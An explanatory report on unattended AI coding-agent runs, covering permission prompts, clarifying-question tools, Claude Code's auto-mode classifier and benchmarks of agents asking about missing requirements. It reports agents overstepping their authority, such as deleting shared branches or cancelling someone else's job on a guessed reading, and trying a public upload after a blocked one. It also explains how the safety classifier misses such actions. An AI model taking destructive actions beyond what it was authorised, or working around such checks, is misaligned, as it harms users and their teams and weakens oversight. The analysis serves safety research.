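# Unattended AI agent runs and the lost chance to ask for clarification

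## What a person does during an agent's run, and what is lost when nobody is there

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and acts on the results. People now give agents real work on code, files, mail and servers, and increasingly leave them to do it alone. They switch off the permission checks, start the agent from a script, send the job to a remote machine, or go to bed while it runs. An unattended run is any run in which no person is available to answer or intervene in time, whatever the permission settings. In some of these runs, the agent has deleted things that the owner wanted to keep. A person at the keyboard would have prevented the damage in some cases, but that depends on which of several quite different things the person would have done.

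### How a run works

A run begins with an instruction in ordinary language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that follows. The model receives the instruction and a list of tools, such as a file editor or a shell (the program that executes typed commands). It then outputs a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as reading a file or running a command. A separate program, the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next call. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the task ends or the user stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor all work this way. An agent on someone's own computer normally runs with that person's privileges, so it can delete anything they can.

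Before the harness executes a call, it may show a permission prompt with the proposed command, which the person can allow or refuse. The model can also produce a clarifying question about what the person meant, which need not mention any command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of how much the scope of a request can matter. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and copies of it can exist both on the user's machine and on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, constructed a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies, but the request did not specify which copies to delete.

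### Veto, answer and interruption

If the user is at the screen, they can veto the delete command when it appears in a permission prompt. If the agent asks beforehand whether the clean-up should include the shared server, they can answer. And if they are watching while the agent lists the branches on the server, they can see that it may be about to delete them and interrupt, even though neither the agent nor the harness has asked for input.

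Claude Code has a separate mechanism for each of these. The model can use a question tool to ask one to four multiple-choice questions, with two to four options each, and applications can let the person type an answer instead. Questions and permission requests both pause the run until the person replies. The person can interrupt through another channel to cancel the work, redirect it or add information without waiting for the agent to ask.

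Harnesses had permission prompts well before they had good ways to ask questions. Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, writes that the approval controls in Codex covered actions but not choices. For example, an agent reorganising a code base may need to know whether old programs must still work after it renames something, but there is no command for the user to approve or refuse. According to Vaughan, the agent could previously either halt or leave a comment in a generated file, which the user might not read in time. The September 2026 version allowed the agent to ask questions without having to stop the run.

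The three forms of help also depend on different things. A person can veto an action that the agent treats as obviously right, but only if the harness shows the action and the person understands it. A person can answer a question only if the agent notices that there is something to ask. To interrupt, a person must watch closely and act quickly, because a delete command may take less than a second.

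In practice, approving commands and answering questions overlap somewhat. Anthropic's harness lets the person edit a command before it runs, or refuse it and attach a reason, which the model then reads. A refusal with the reason "local branches only" in effect answers a question the model didn't ask. But the person has to work out that there was a question, and the only clue is a command they may not understand.

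Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asking about a vague request 13% of the time. The most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context, so they were often giving the agent information it had not asked for. These figures describe ordinary use and cannot show how many of the stops or interruptions prevented damage.

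### What each arrangement takes away

Agent runs described as "without a human in the loop" differ in which kinds of human involvement they remove, though people often treat them as one condition.

| Arrangement | Veto | Answer | Interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person reviews every risky action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bypass mode, person nearby | Almost none | Yes | Yes, if watching |
| Headless run | Replaced by rules fixed in advance | Usually none | Only from outside the run |
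| Background agent | Depends on the product | Late or none | Only if someone looks in |
| Overnight run | Not before morning | Not before morning | None |
| Person present but not reading | In form only | Yes, if they notice the question | Unlikely |

Bypass mode, which users also call YOLO mode, lets tool calls run without a permission prompt. It appeals to users because most of the requests they would otherwise have to approve are harmless. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI of 10,000 actions by its own staff's agents, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what a command can reach. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automatic reviewer that took the user's place refused only seven of them.

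An agent can still ask its user questions when permission prompts are switched off. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a few kinds of call still reach the person in bypass mode, including the question tool and commands to remove the home directory or other critical locations. If someone is nearby, the agent can therefore ask them what they meant, even though they can no longer veto nearly all of its actions. Claude Code's much stricter "dontAsk" mode refuses every call that would have produced a prompt, including calls to the question tool. The strictness of a permission setting is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent can find out what its user meant.

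In Claude Code, subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task, cannot use the question tool. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, their permission prompts do appear in the user's main session, even when they run in the background. Earlier versions refused background calls that needed permission. A person can therefore forbid a subagent's action but cannot receive a question from it, which is the opposite of bypass mode.

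In a headless run, a script starts the agent and there is no screen on which a question could appear. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* recommends headless runs for automated pipelines and scheduled jobs, with the sandbox and approval settings fixed beforehand. OpenAI's *Command line options* recommends the approval setting "never" for such runs. A person still exercises some judgement by choosing these settings, but does so before knowing which commands the agent will propose.

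When nobody is there to approve a call, the default setting determines whether it runs. In current versions of Claude Code, a headless run refuses such calls unless a rule or other software approves them. If the user adds the bypass flag, nearly every call runs, and the harness refuses the few that would still have prompted for approval. Anthropic recommends using the flag in a headless run only inside a container or virtual machine whose contents the user can safely lose. Developers can also have the application send a notification, save the session, and resume it when someone replies. A person can then still veto a call or answer a question, but the run has to wait for the reply.

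Background agents work on a remote or separate machine and report when they finish. Their opportunity to ask questions varies a good deal by product and even by type of session. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people instruct through chat services such as Telegram and Slack, has a question tool for decisions that belong to the user. According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the tool is available only in primary sessions on services that can display a question, and hidden subagents do not receive it. A person can usually stop a background agent, but first they need a reason to look. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* makes a similar distinction between a level where the user hands over a bounded task and stays near enough to interrupt, and the next level, where the agent plans, acts and tests in a cycle until it meets some condition.

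An overnight run may use the same settings as a daytime one, but the person is asleep, so every request waits for them. If the harness requires permission, the first prompt stops the work for the night. That is safe, but little gets done, which gives people a reason to choose bypass mode before they go to bed. Questions from the agent can stop the work in the same way. In mid-2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a question left unanswered for a while would close and the agent would carry on. Thariq, the engineer who made the question tool, explained on Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs. He apologised for how the change had been released, and added that the tool was not originally meant as a safety gate, although some users had come to treat it as one. One user replied that the problem was real, because they had left what they hoped would be an hours-long job and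 returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask something. In July Anthropic made the timeout optional. A June 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, discusses similar behaviour in Cursor.

Silence is also handled differently for a veto and an answer. In bypass mode, Claude Code's prompt for deleting a critical location has a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, the harness treats the silence as "no" and refuses the deletion, and the agent continues with something else. "No" does not answer a question like "which branches did you mean?", so when the optional question timeout runs out, the harness tells the agent that the user may be away, and the agent proceeds on its own judgement. A designer can build a safe default into the deletion prompt, but an unanswered question is handled safely only if the agent picks the cautious interpretation by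 itself.

A person may also be at the desk but approve whatever appears. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. One explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as prompts accumulate. Another is that a prompt may give even a careful reader little information. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of file misuse and found uninformative prompts among the causes in 31. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In such a session the person has no real veto, but might still give a useful reply to a direct question in plain language.

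### When it pays to ask

A simple decision model, based on work on office software, helps show how an agent's choice changes when nobody can answer its questions. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research considered a scheduling assistant that could not be certain what its user wanted. The assistant estimates the probability that the user has a certain goal, then compares the expected value of acting with that of not acting. It can also ask the user, which tends to be the best option when the probability is too low to act on but too high to ignore. Horvitz (2007) later described the same choice more generally, as one between acting, not acting and pausing to learn more.

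For a vague request such as the one about the branches, the agent can act on the broad reading (delete the old branches everywhere), act on the narrow one (delete only the local copies), or ask. Let p be the chance that the broad reading is wrong and L the loss if the agent acts on it anyway. Let d be the cost of doing too little, which the user bears if they wanted the broad reading and got the narrow one. Let c be the cost of asking. The expected costs are then:

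- broad reading: pL
- narrow reading: (1 − p)d
- asking: c

The agent picks the option with the smallest expected cost. The numbers here are illustrative. A wrong deletion costs 10,000, say in hours of other people's work at some hourly rate. Doing too little costs 20, because the user has to give a second instruction. Asking costs 2 when someone is there to reply, and 400 when the run sits idle until a reply comes in the morning. The true chance that the broad reading is wrong is 0.05. The table shows what an agent would do if it estimated that chance correctly and if it were overconfident.

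| Agent's estimate of p | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Choice if attended (asking costs 2) | Choice if unattended (asking costs 400) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 500 | 19 | Ask | Narrow reading |
| 0.001 | 10 | 19.98 | Ask | Broad reading: deletes |
| 0.0001 | 1 | about 20 | Broad reading: deletes | Broad reading: deletes |

An agent with the correct estimate asks when it can. When it can't, it takes the narrow reading and leaves the shared branches alone, so the user loses a little convenience and no harm follows. The agent that puts the risk at one in a thousand also asks if someone is there. Left alone, it deletes, because it estimates an expected loss of 10 from deleting and 19.98 from the narrow reading. The true expected loss from deleting is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500. Here the user's absence does turn a vague request into a destructive act. The agent that puts the risk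 at one in ten thousand deletes without asking, even when its user is there to answer.

The user's absence, then, changes the agent's choice only if the agent has noticed some doubt. With someone present, the agent asks once its estimate of p exceeds c/L, or 0.0002. Alone, it switches from the broad reading to the narrow one once its estimate exceeds d/(L + d), or roughly 0.002. Absence therefore makes the agent delete when it would otherwise have asked only if its estimate falls between those two values. At lower estimates, it deletes whether or not anyone is there. At higher ones, working alone only leads it to do less than the user may have wanted, and beyond 0.9 it would take the narrow reading even with someone present.

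The width of this band depends on how much is lost when a job is left half-finished. Suppose doing too little wastes the whole night, raising d from 20 to 1,000. An agent with the correct estimate of 0.05 would then stop until morning, at a loss of 400. But the unattended agent now deletes at any estimate below 0.04, so the dangerous band stretches from 0.0002 to 0.04. Pressure to finish before morning therefore makes absence considerably more dangerous, even with the same request and the same agent.

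Misjudging how much harm an action could do has much the same effect as misreading the request. Anthropic distinguishes an overeager agent, which understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from one that makes an honest mistake about the reach of an action, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Suppose an agent correctly sets p at 0.05 but believes the loss would be only 100. It then compares an expected loss of 5 for the broad reading with 19 for the narrow one, so it asks if someone is there to answer and deletes if nobody is. If it believes the loss would be only 20, it deletes in both cases.

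Real agents need not do this calculation, and "estimate" is shorthand for how their behaviour weighs the risk. A harness can change that behaviour directly. For example, Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check risky actions, and it also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. This amounts to raising c while the user is still at the desk. The calculation also assumes that a harmless narrow reading exists, and some requests have none. Another user in Anthropic's examples said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest matching name on a shared cluster. The only cautious alternative to guessing or asking was to cancel nothing.

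When an agent sees no reason to ask, a person can protect against its mistakes only by vetoing an action or interrupting the agent. If a permission prompt shows the deletion and the person catches nine in ten wrong deletions, the expected loss falls from 500 to 50, however confident the agent was, but it stays at 500 if the person clicks "allow" without reading.

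## Claude Code: from approving each action to an automatic check

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user for permission before every file write and shell command, then wait for a reply. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced a replacement, Anthropic calls this default safe but acknowledges that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

The quick way to stop approving each action was the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which starts Claude Code in bypass mode. Anthropic put a warning in the flag's name, and the first interactive session in this mode opens with a dialog that asks the user to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks. On Linux and macOS, the program also refuses to start in bypass mode under an administrator account unless it detects a sandbox. Users could get nearly the same result more slowly by clicking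 "don't ask again" on prompts or by writing standing rules into a settings file to allow certain commands.

Auto mode is a middle option between manual approval and no checks. A second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic released it as a research preview for Team customers in late March 2026 (*Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026) and brought it to the individual Pro plan in May (*Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). Anthropic later announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Customers on Enterprise plans, the API and other companies' clouds still had to switch it on. An update on 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps from the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team.

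By November 2026, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider, from version 2.1.283 onward. People who had already chosen another mode keep it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the old default, now called Manual, is still the starting mode for headless runs and for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Anyone who wants auto mode for an unattended job therefore has to request it explicitly.

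Claude Code gained a tool for asking clarifying questions in October 2025, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Changelog* (2025). Anthropic narrowed the tool's use with the release of the model Claude Opus 4.8, according to release notes copied in *Compare Versions*. The agent had sometimes asked multiple-choice questions despite having enough context, and it now keeps them for decisions it cannot make itself. Auto mode also discourages clarifying questions, except where the user's prompt or a stored set of instructions relies on them.

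So Claude Code came to ask users for fewer approvals and fewer answers over roughly the same period. Anthropic's published case for the new default is mostly about approvals, and one of its figures suggests that people take requests for their opinion more seriously than requests for approval.

### What users did with the prompts

By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of permission prompts, up from 93%. Anthropic infers that many people were clicking by reflex, though it notes that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

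A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, allowed 99% of the requests in the company's snapshot. Users' settings are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

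These figures suggest that the effect of auto mode depended on how closely users had been checking commands before. It added a check to the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode, where there had been almost none. For someone who read every command carefully, it replaced their judgement with a classifier's, which Anthropic describes as arguably a step backwards. The new default's overall effect on safety depends on how many users were in each group, which the approval rate does not measure.

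In plan mode, the agent researches a task and proposes an approach before it edits anything. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. The option to reject a plan invites the user to explain what should change, so a rejection usually includes an explanation. A plan also gives users more to disagree with than a single command does, and people may choose plan mode for work they already have opinions about. Still, the gap suggests that users haven't stopped reading altogether. They seem to engage when the text describes what the agent intends to do in words they can judge.

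### Longer runs and less approval

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how people were using Claude Code just before auto mode existed. Its main measure of unsupervised work is turn length, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median barely changed from about 45 seconds.

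The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. The study's figures on turns cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out headless runs, in which nobody could have answered a question.

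People used full auto-approval more as they gained experience with the agent, from about 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however closely the user supervises. The data also don't show whether the user was watching during an uninterrupted turn.

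Claude Code also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or miss the right moment to ask, but calls the ability to recognise uncertainty an important complement to permission systems and encourages other developers to train for it. Auto mode, however, nudges the agent to keep going.

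Data from Anthropic's public API, where other companies build their own agents, suggest that human involvement falls as tasks get harder. The researchers used Claude to classify individual tool calls, and it found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

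With auto mode as the default, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published alongside the August announcement. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, describes an agent that started at 10 p.m., ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests (proposed code changes for colleagues to review). Zhou's overnight agents work on improving a numerical score, so they can check whether a change helped and have less to ask about than an agent told to tidy something up.

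The same customers go back to manual review for actions that would be hard to undo or that affect other people. Zhou checks each code review that Claude writes on his behalf before it goes to colleagues. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, verifies every tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

### How auto mode evaluates an action

Most tool calls never reach the classifier. As Anthropic describes the design, the harness sorts them into three tiers:

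1. Calls that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules, with one exception: when a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Otherwise the classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, on the reasoning that the user can inspect them later through version control. The current version makes exceptions for some protected locations, such as the folder that holds the repository's history.
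3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations beyond the project folder and the launch of subagents.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single word, yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the second stage examines the same material and reasons in writing before giving a verdict. This clears false alarms without requiring written reasoning for every action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

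In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed everything the agent had written in its own words, so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removed the results of tool calls, because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic has since given the classifier the project's standing instructions as well. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now also receives a report on whether such work exists.

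When a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", the agent picked a job from the cluster's list by its name. Under this restriction, the classifier would receive the request and the delete command but not the list, so it could not determine whether the agent found the job's identifier or invented it. It could determine that the user never named that job, which is enough to block the command because the job might belong to someone else.

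Under the general rule behind this verdict, the user's words establish what is authorised, and anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user who said "clean up old branches" authorised some cleanup, but the agent chose the shared server and the pattern, so auto mode should block the deletion. Likewise, under the classifier's instructions, "can we fix this?" is a question, not permission to start fixing.

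Anthropic has since turned this principle into many specific rules. The mid-2026 release notes copied in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183* describe a rule that blocks git commands that discard local work, unless the user asked to discard it. Commands that tear down cloud infrastructure are also blocked, unless the user asked to tear down those specific resources. By November the list also covered deleting stored data or running services that the agent hadn't created in the session and the user hadn't named. Another rule blocks a recursive deletion whose target is a variable the classifier cannot resolve. In most of these cases, whether an action is allowed depends on whether the user named its target.

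Subagents need a separate check because the main agent's guess can look like the user's instruction. The main agent writes the subagent's instructions, and the subagent receives them in place of a user message. If the main agent has wrongly decided that "old branches" includes the ones on the server, the subagent receives what looks like an explicit request to delete them. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's original wording.

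### Which dangerous actions get through

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted something its user did not want. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. Employees had refused these actions at the time or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the set excludes harm that nobody noticed. The sample is also small, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

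In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites the history of a branch on the server), but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

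The results for the two stages point to the same weakness. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions. The second stage examines only what the first has flagged, so about six in ten of the final misses must be actions that the first stage flagged and the second approved. The reasoning that leads the second stage to approve harmless commands apparently also leads it to approve some harmful ones.

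A command usually shows whether an action is dangerous, but whether the user consents to it depends on what they had in mind. The classifier has no more information about that than the agent, and often has less, because it cannot read what the agent found. Replacing the user with a classifier therefore means checking the agent's guess about what the user wants against another guess. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that risky actions might pass when the user's intent was ambiguous.

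Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of ambiguity in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for work on software infrastructure that had a clear goal but left the target, the reach of the action or its risk unclear. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and they compared auto mode's verdict on each action with the correct one.

| Test | Material | Dangerous actions missed |
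| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 actions from its own staff's sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 1,000 generated attempts | 5.7% |
| Anthropic with Apollo Research, after improvements | Synthetic attacks inserted into coding sessions | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, whole system | 253 actions on vague requests | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, classifier only | The 160 of those actions it reviewed | 70.3% |

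Part of the 81% comes from the tiers, because more than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. The problem was worst in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the files that record a system's state.

The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed. On these requests, it was no more likely to block a dangerous action (just under 30%) than an acceptable one (31.9%). Ji and colleagues stress that their deliberately ambiguous workload differs from ordinary use, so the results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested the research preview in its first weeks, before Anthropic added many of its rules on deletion, but ordinary edits in the working folder still skip the classifier.

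The harder test is probably more relevant to someone who leaves a vague request running overnight. In the earlier branch example, the expected loss from a wrong deletion was 500 without a check. A check would reduce that to 85 if it missed 17% of wrong deletions, but only to 405 if it missed 81%.

The classifier can also miss a harmful action because a command's text may not reveal what it does. In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one user asks the agent to update a database by running "make migrate". The command matches the request exactly, but the project's script also deletes three tables, and auto mode allowed it. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should consider a command's real effects. It can do so when the agent has just written the script, because the script's text is in an earlier tool call. A script that was already in the project appears only in a tool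 result, if at all, and the harness strips tool results from the classifier's input.

Wu and colleagues measured harm as well as the classifier's decisions. Across 682 tasks with a built-in hazard, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. The share of tasks completed safely was also lower with auto mode, at 44.0% compared with 57.4%, because the agent declined or paused more often. Neither the agent nor the classifier was an Anthropic model, and the agent without approval ran in a different harness, so the difference is only a rough guide to auto mode's benefit in normal use. Anthropic's own comparisons with human reviewers, including a study with 1,053 paid testers, are much more favourable to auto mode.

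### After a block

The run normally continues after a block. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the restriction. A false alarm therefore leads to one retry rather than the loss of a night's work. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

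If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary permission prompts return. Once the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. In the original design, a headless run that reached either limit ended, because there was nobody to prompt. Anthropic has since changed this so that the harness still refuses the action, but the run continues unless the developer has supplied another program to handle permission requests.

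The newer behaviour keeps a few false alarms from ending a job, but it also removes a limit on how often an unattended agent can attempt a dangerous action. If each new attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of five attempts would succeed 61% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the risk should grow more slowly than this, but it does grow. Interactive sessions can now behave similarly, because on 6 November Anthropic added a setting that refuses any call that would wait on a permission prompt and lets the agent carry on.

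An agent learns very little from a refusal about what the user wanted. In most sessions, the refusal includes only the rule that the action matched. If the agent is blocked from deleting branches on the server, it knows that the request as worded doesn't permit the deletion, but it doesn't know whether the user wanted those branches gone. It can delete the local copies, ask, or report that part of the job remains undone.

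A user who is present can lift many blocks by replying in the conversation, but the reply must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. "You can force-push," for example, doesn't lift the block because it doesn't name the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing permission. Because the user has to supply a detail that was missing from the original request, the block can serve as a clarifying question, but during an overnight run nobody is there to answer it.

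Users can also set limits in advance. If someone writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. However, the harness keeps no separate record of these limits, and the classifier rereads the conversation at each check. In a long session, context compaction (the automatic shortening of the history) can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule in the settings, which applies in every mode. A deny rule works well for "never push", but the user has to foresee the dangerous action, which is difficult when they haven't noticed that their request is vague.

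### Approvals and questions in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic reviewer, but relies more heavily on its sandbox. As Wu and colleagues point out, the default sandbox has no network access, and the reviewer examines only requests to leave the workspace. A command to delete branches on a shared server would need network access, so it should be reviewed. A shell command that deletes the user's own files inside the workspace would not be reviewed, whereas Claude Code's auto mode generally sends such commands to its classifier. Codex users can also choose a Full Access mode, which corresponds to Claude Code's bypass mode. Codex no longer has to stop a run to ask the user a question.

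In Cursor, a question can time out even while the user is answering it. In the forum post *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user describes testing three cases in version 3.7.40: giving no answer, typing part of one, and selecting an option without pressing "Continue". All three timed out, and Cursor sent the agent a message each time. Claude Code leaves its question timeout off by default, and when it shows a countdown for deleting a critical location, pressing any key stops the countdown.

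## Tests of whether coding agents ask about missing requirements

Having a person available to answer an agent's questions helps only if the agent asks them and the answers change what it does. Several research groups tested this in 2026. They removed part of the user's requirements from a task and, in most cases, gave the agent a simulated user who knew the missing part. Most of these benchmarks score whether the finished software works, so they are better evidence of how much answers help than of how dangerous it is for an agent to guess.

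### What an answer adds to the result

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent plays the freelancer and starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files and data. A second model plays the client, who knows the full requirements and answers focused questions. If the agent asks for everything at once, the client tells it to pick a topic first. A third model checks each reply before the agent receives it. The saved conversations contain 4,418 questions, or about five per run if they all came from the main comparison. The checker sent back 561 replies, and 46% of them changed from wrong to right. Real clients have no such checker, so these agents received unusually reliable answers.

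Once the agent decides it knows enough, it builds the software without further contact, as in an unattended run that starts after the user has answered its questions. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every acceptance test. Of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks (67%) and GLM-5.3 Flash the fewest (39%). Claude Opus 5 solved 63%.

The researchers also ran two of the models with no client, and again with the complete requirements stated at the start. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 6% of the tasks with nobody to ask, 49% when it could ask, and 75% with everything stated. The drop to 6% is probably due in part to the tests, which call the program through a fixed interface. An agent that guesses a different output format therefore fails, even where a real client might have asked only for a small correction. Luna still got 37.5% of individual requirements right with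 nobody to ask, but each task has about five requirements, and one wrong guess is enough to fail the task.

The instructions tell every agent to ask, so the results don't measure how often these models would ask unprompted. They do suggest that the agents stop asking too soon. There was no limit on the number of questions, but on average the models ended the conversation with only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed.

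Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used smaller tasks, bug reports from open-source projects. They had GPT-5 rewrite each report without certain kinds of information, then gave 700 of the rewritten reports to an agent that could not ask questions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the complete reports to 23.7%. On a set of 250 reports, they then had a separate model question a simulated user before the agent began, which recovered most of the loss.

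In both studies, the instructions tell the agent to ask questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to ask. Each of their 300 tasks has three to five gaps, such as a missing threshold or two contradictory requirements, which the agent usually discovers only while working. The agent can use a tool to ask a simulated person, who answers only questions about one of the gaps. The researchers kept only tasks that their reference models almost never solved without asking, so the low scores in the "nobody to answer" column follow from how the tasks were selected and are not a finding.

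| Test | Agent | Nobody to answer | Someone to answer | Everything stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Seed OSS 36B, with questions by GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database queries | Claude Opus 4.6, best of three attempts | 5% or less | 39.3% | 90.7% |
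| Trinh and colleagues, software repair | Claude Opus 4.6, best of three attempts | 5% or less | 9.4% | 69.1% |

In comparisons of the same agent with and without someone to answer its questions, the agent does better when someone is there. When the instructions call for questions, the answers recover between half and roughly two thirds of the performance lost to missing information. When the agent has to decide for itself whether to ask, they recover less than half, and very little on software repair. Judgement about whether to ask does not explain all of this difference, because the HiL-Bench tasks also require the agent to find every gap, and the models tested are older than those in SWE-Clar.

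These three tests show that an answer helps an agent build the right thing. It seems reasonable to expect that an answer also helps an agent delete the right thing, but none of the tests measures that or counts what the agent damaged.

### Which questions help, and when

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate which missing information matters most. A Shapley value is an input's average contribution to a prediction across all combinations of the other inputs. Error details, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the strongest association with success (0.183), followed by guidance on how to implement the fix (0.098). Descriptions of the expected behavior had a weaker association (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is tentative. Version and environment details ranked third even though they were missing from just 3% of badly specified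 reports, so information that people rarely leave out can still matter.

A question about something important is still useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete bug report contained the answer, and only about 37% of GPT-5's questions met that standard. The answerable ones tended to be about something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error trace or giving a version number. An ordinary user can't answer a question like "What is the middleware execution order?" Asking more questions did not reliably help, because a smaller share were answerable as the number grew.

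By this standard, "did you mean only the local branches?" is close to ideal. It is short, it concerns the user's own wishes, and the user can answer it without technical investigation. The requests that lead to wrong deletions may therefore be easier to clarify than the average bug report, provided the agent notices the ambiguity.

Li and colleagues also tested the timing of questions. In one arrangement the agent asked everything before it began to code, and in the other it could alternate between asking and coding. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% when it could ask throughout, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that agents mixed up assumptions they had already abandoned with the current requirements. Clients in the original Upwork conversations also tended to give details early, and on average 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request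 came out in the first quarter of the conversation.

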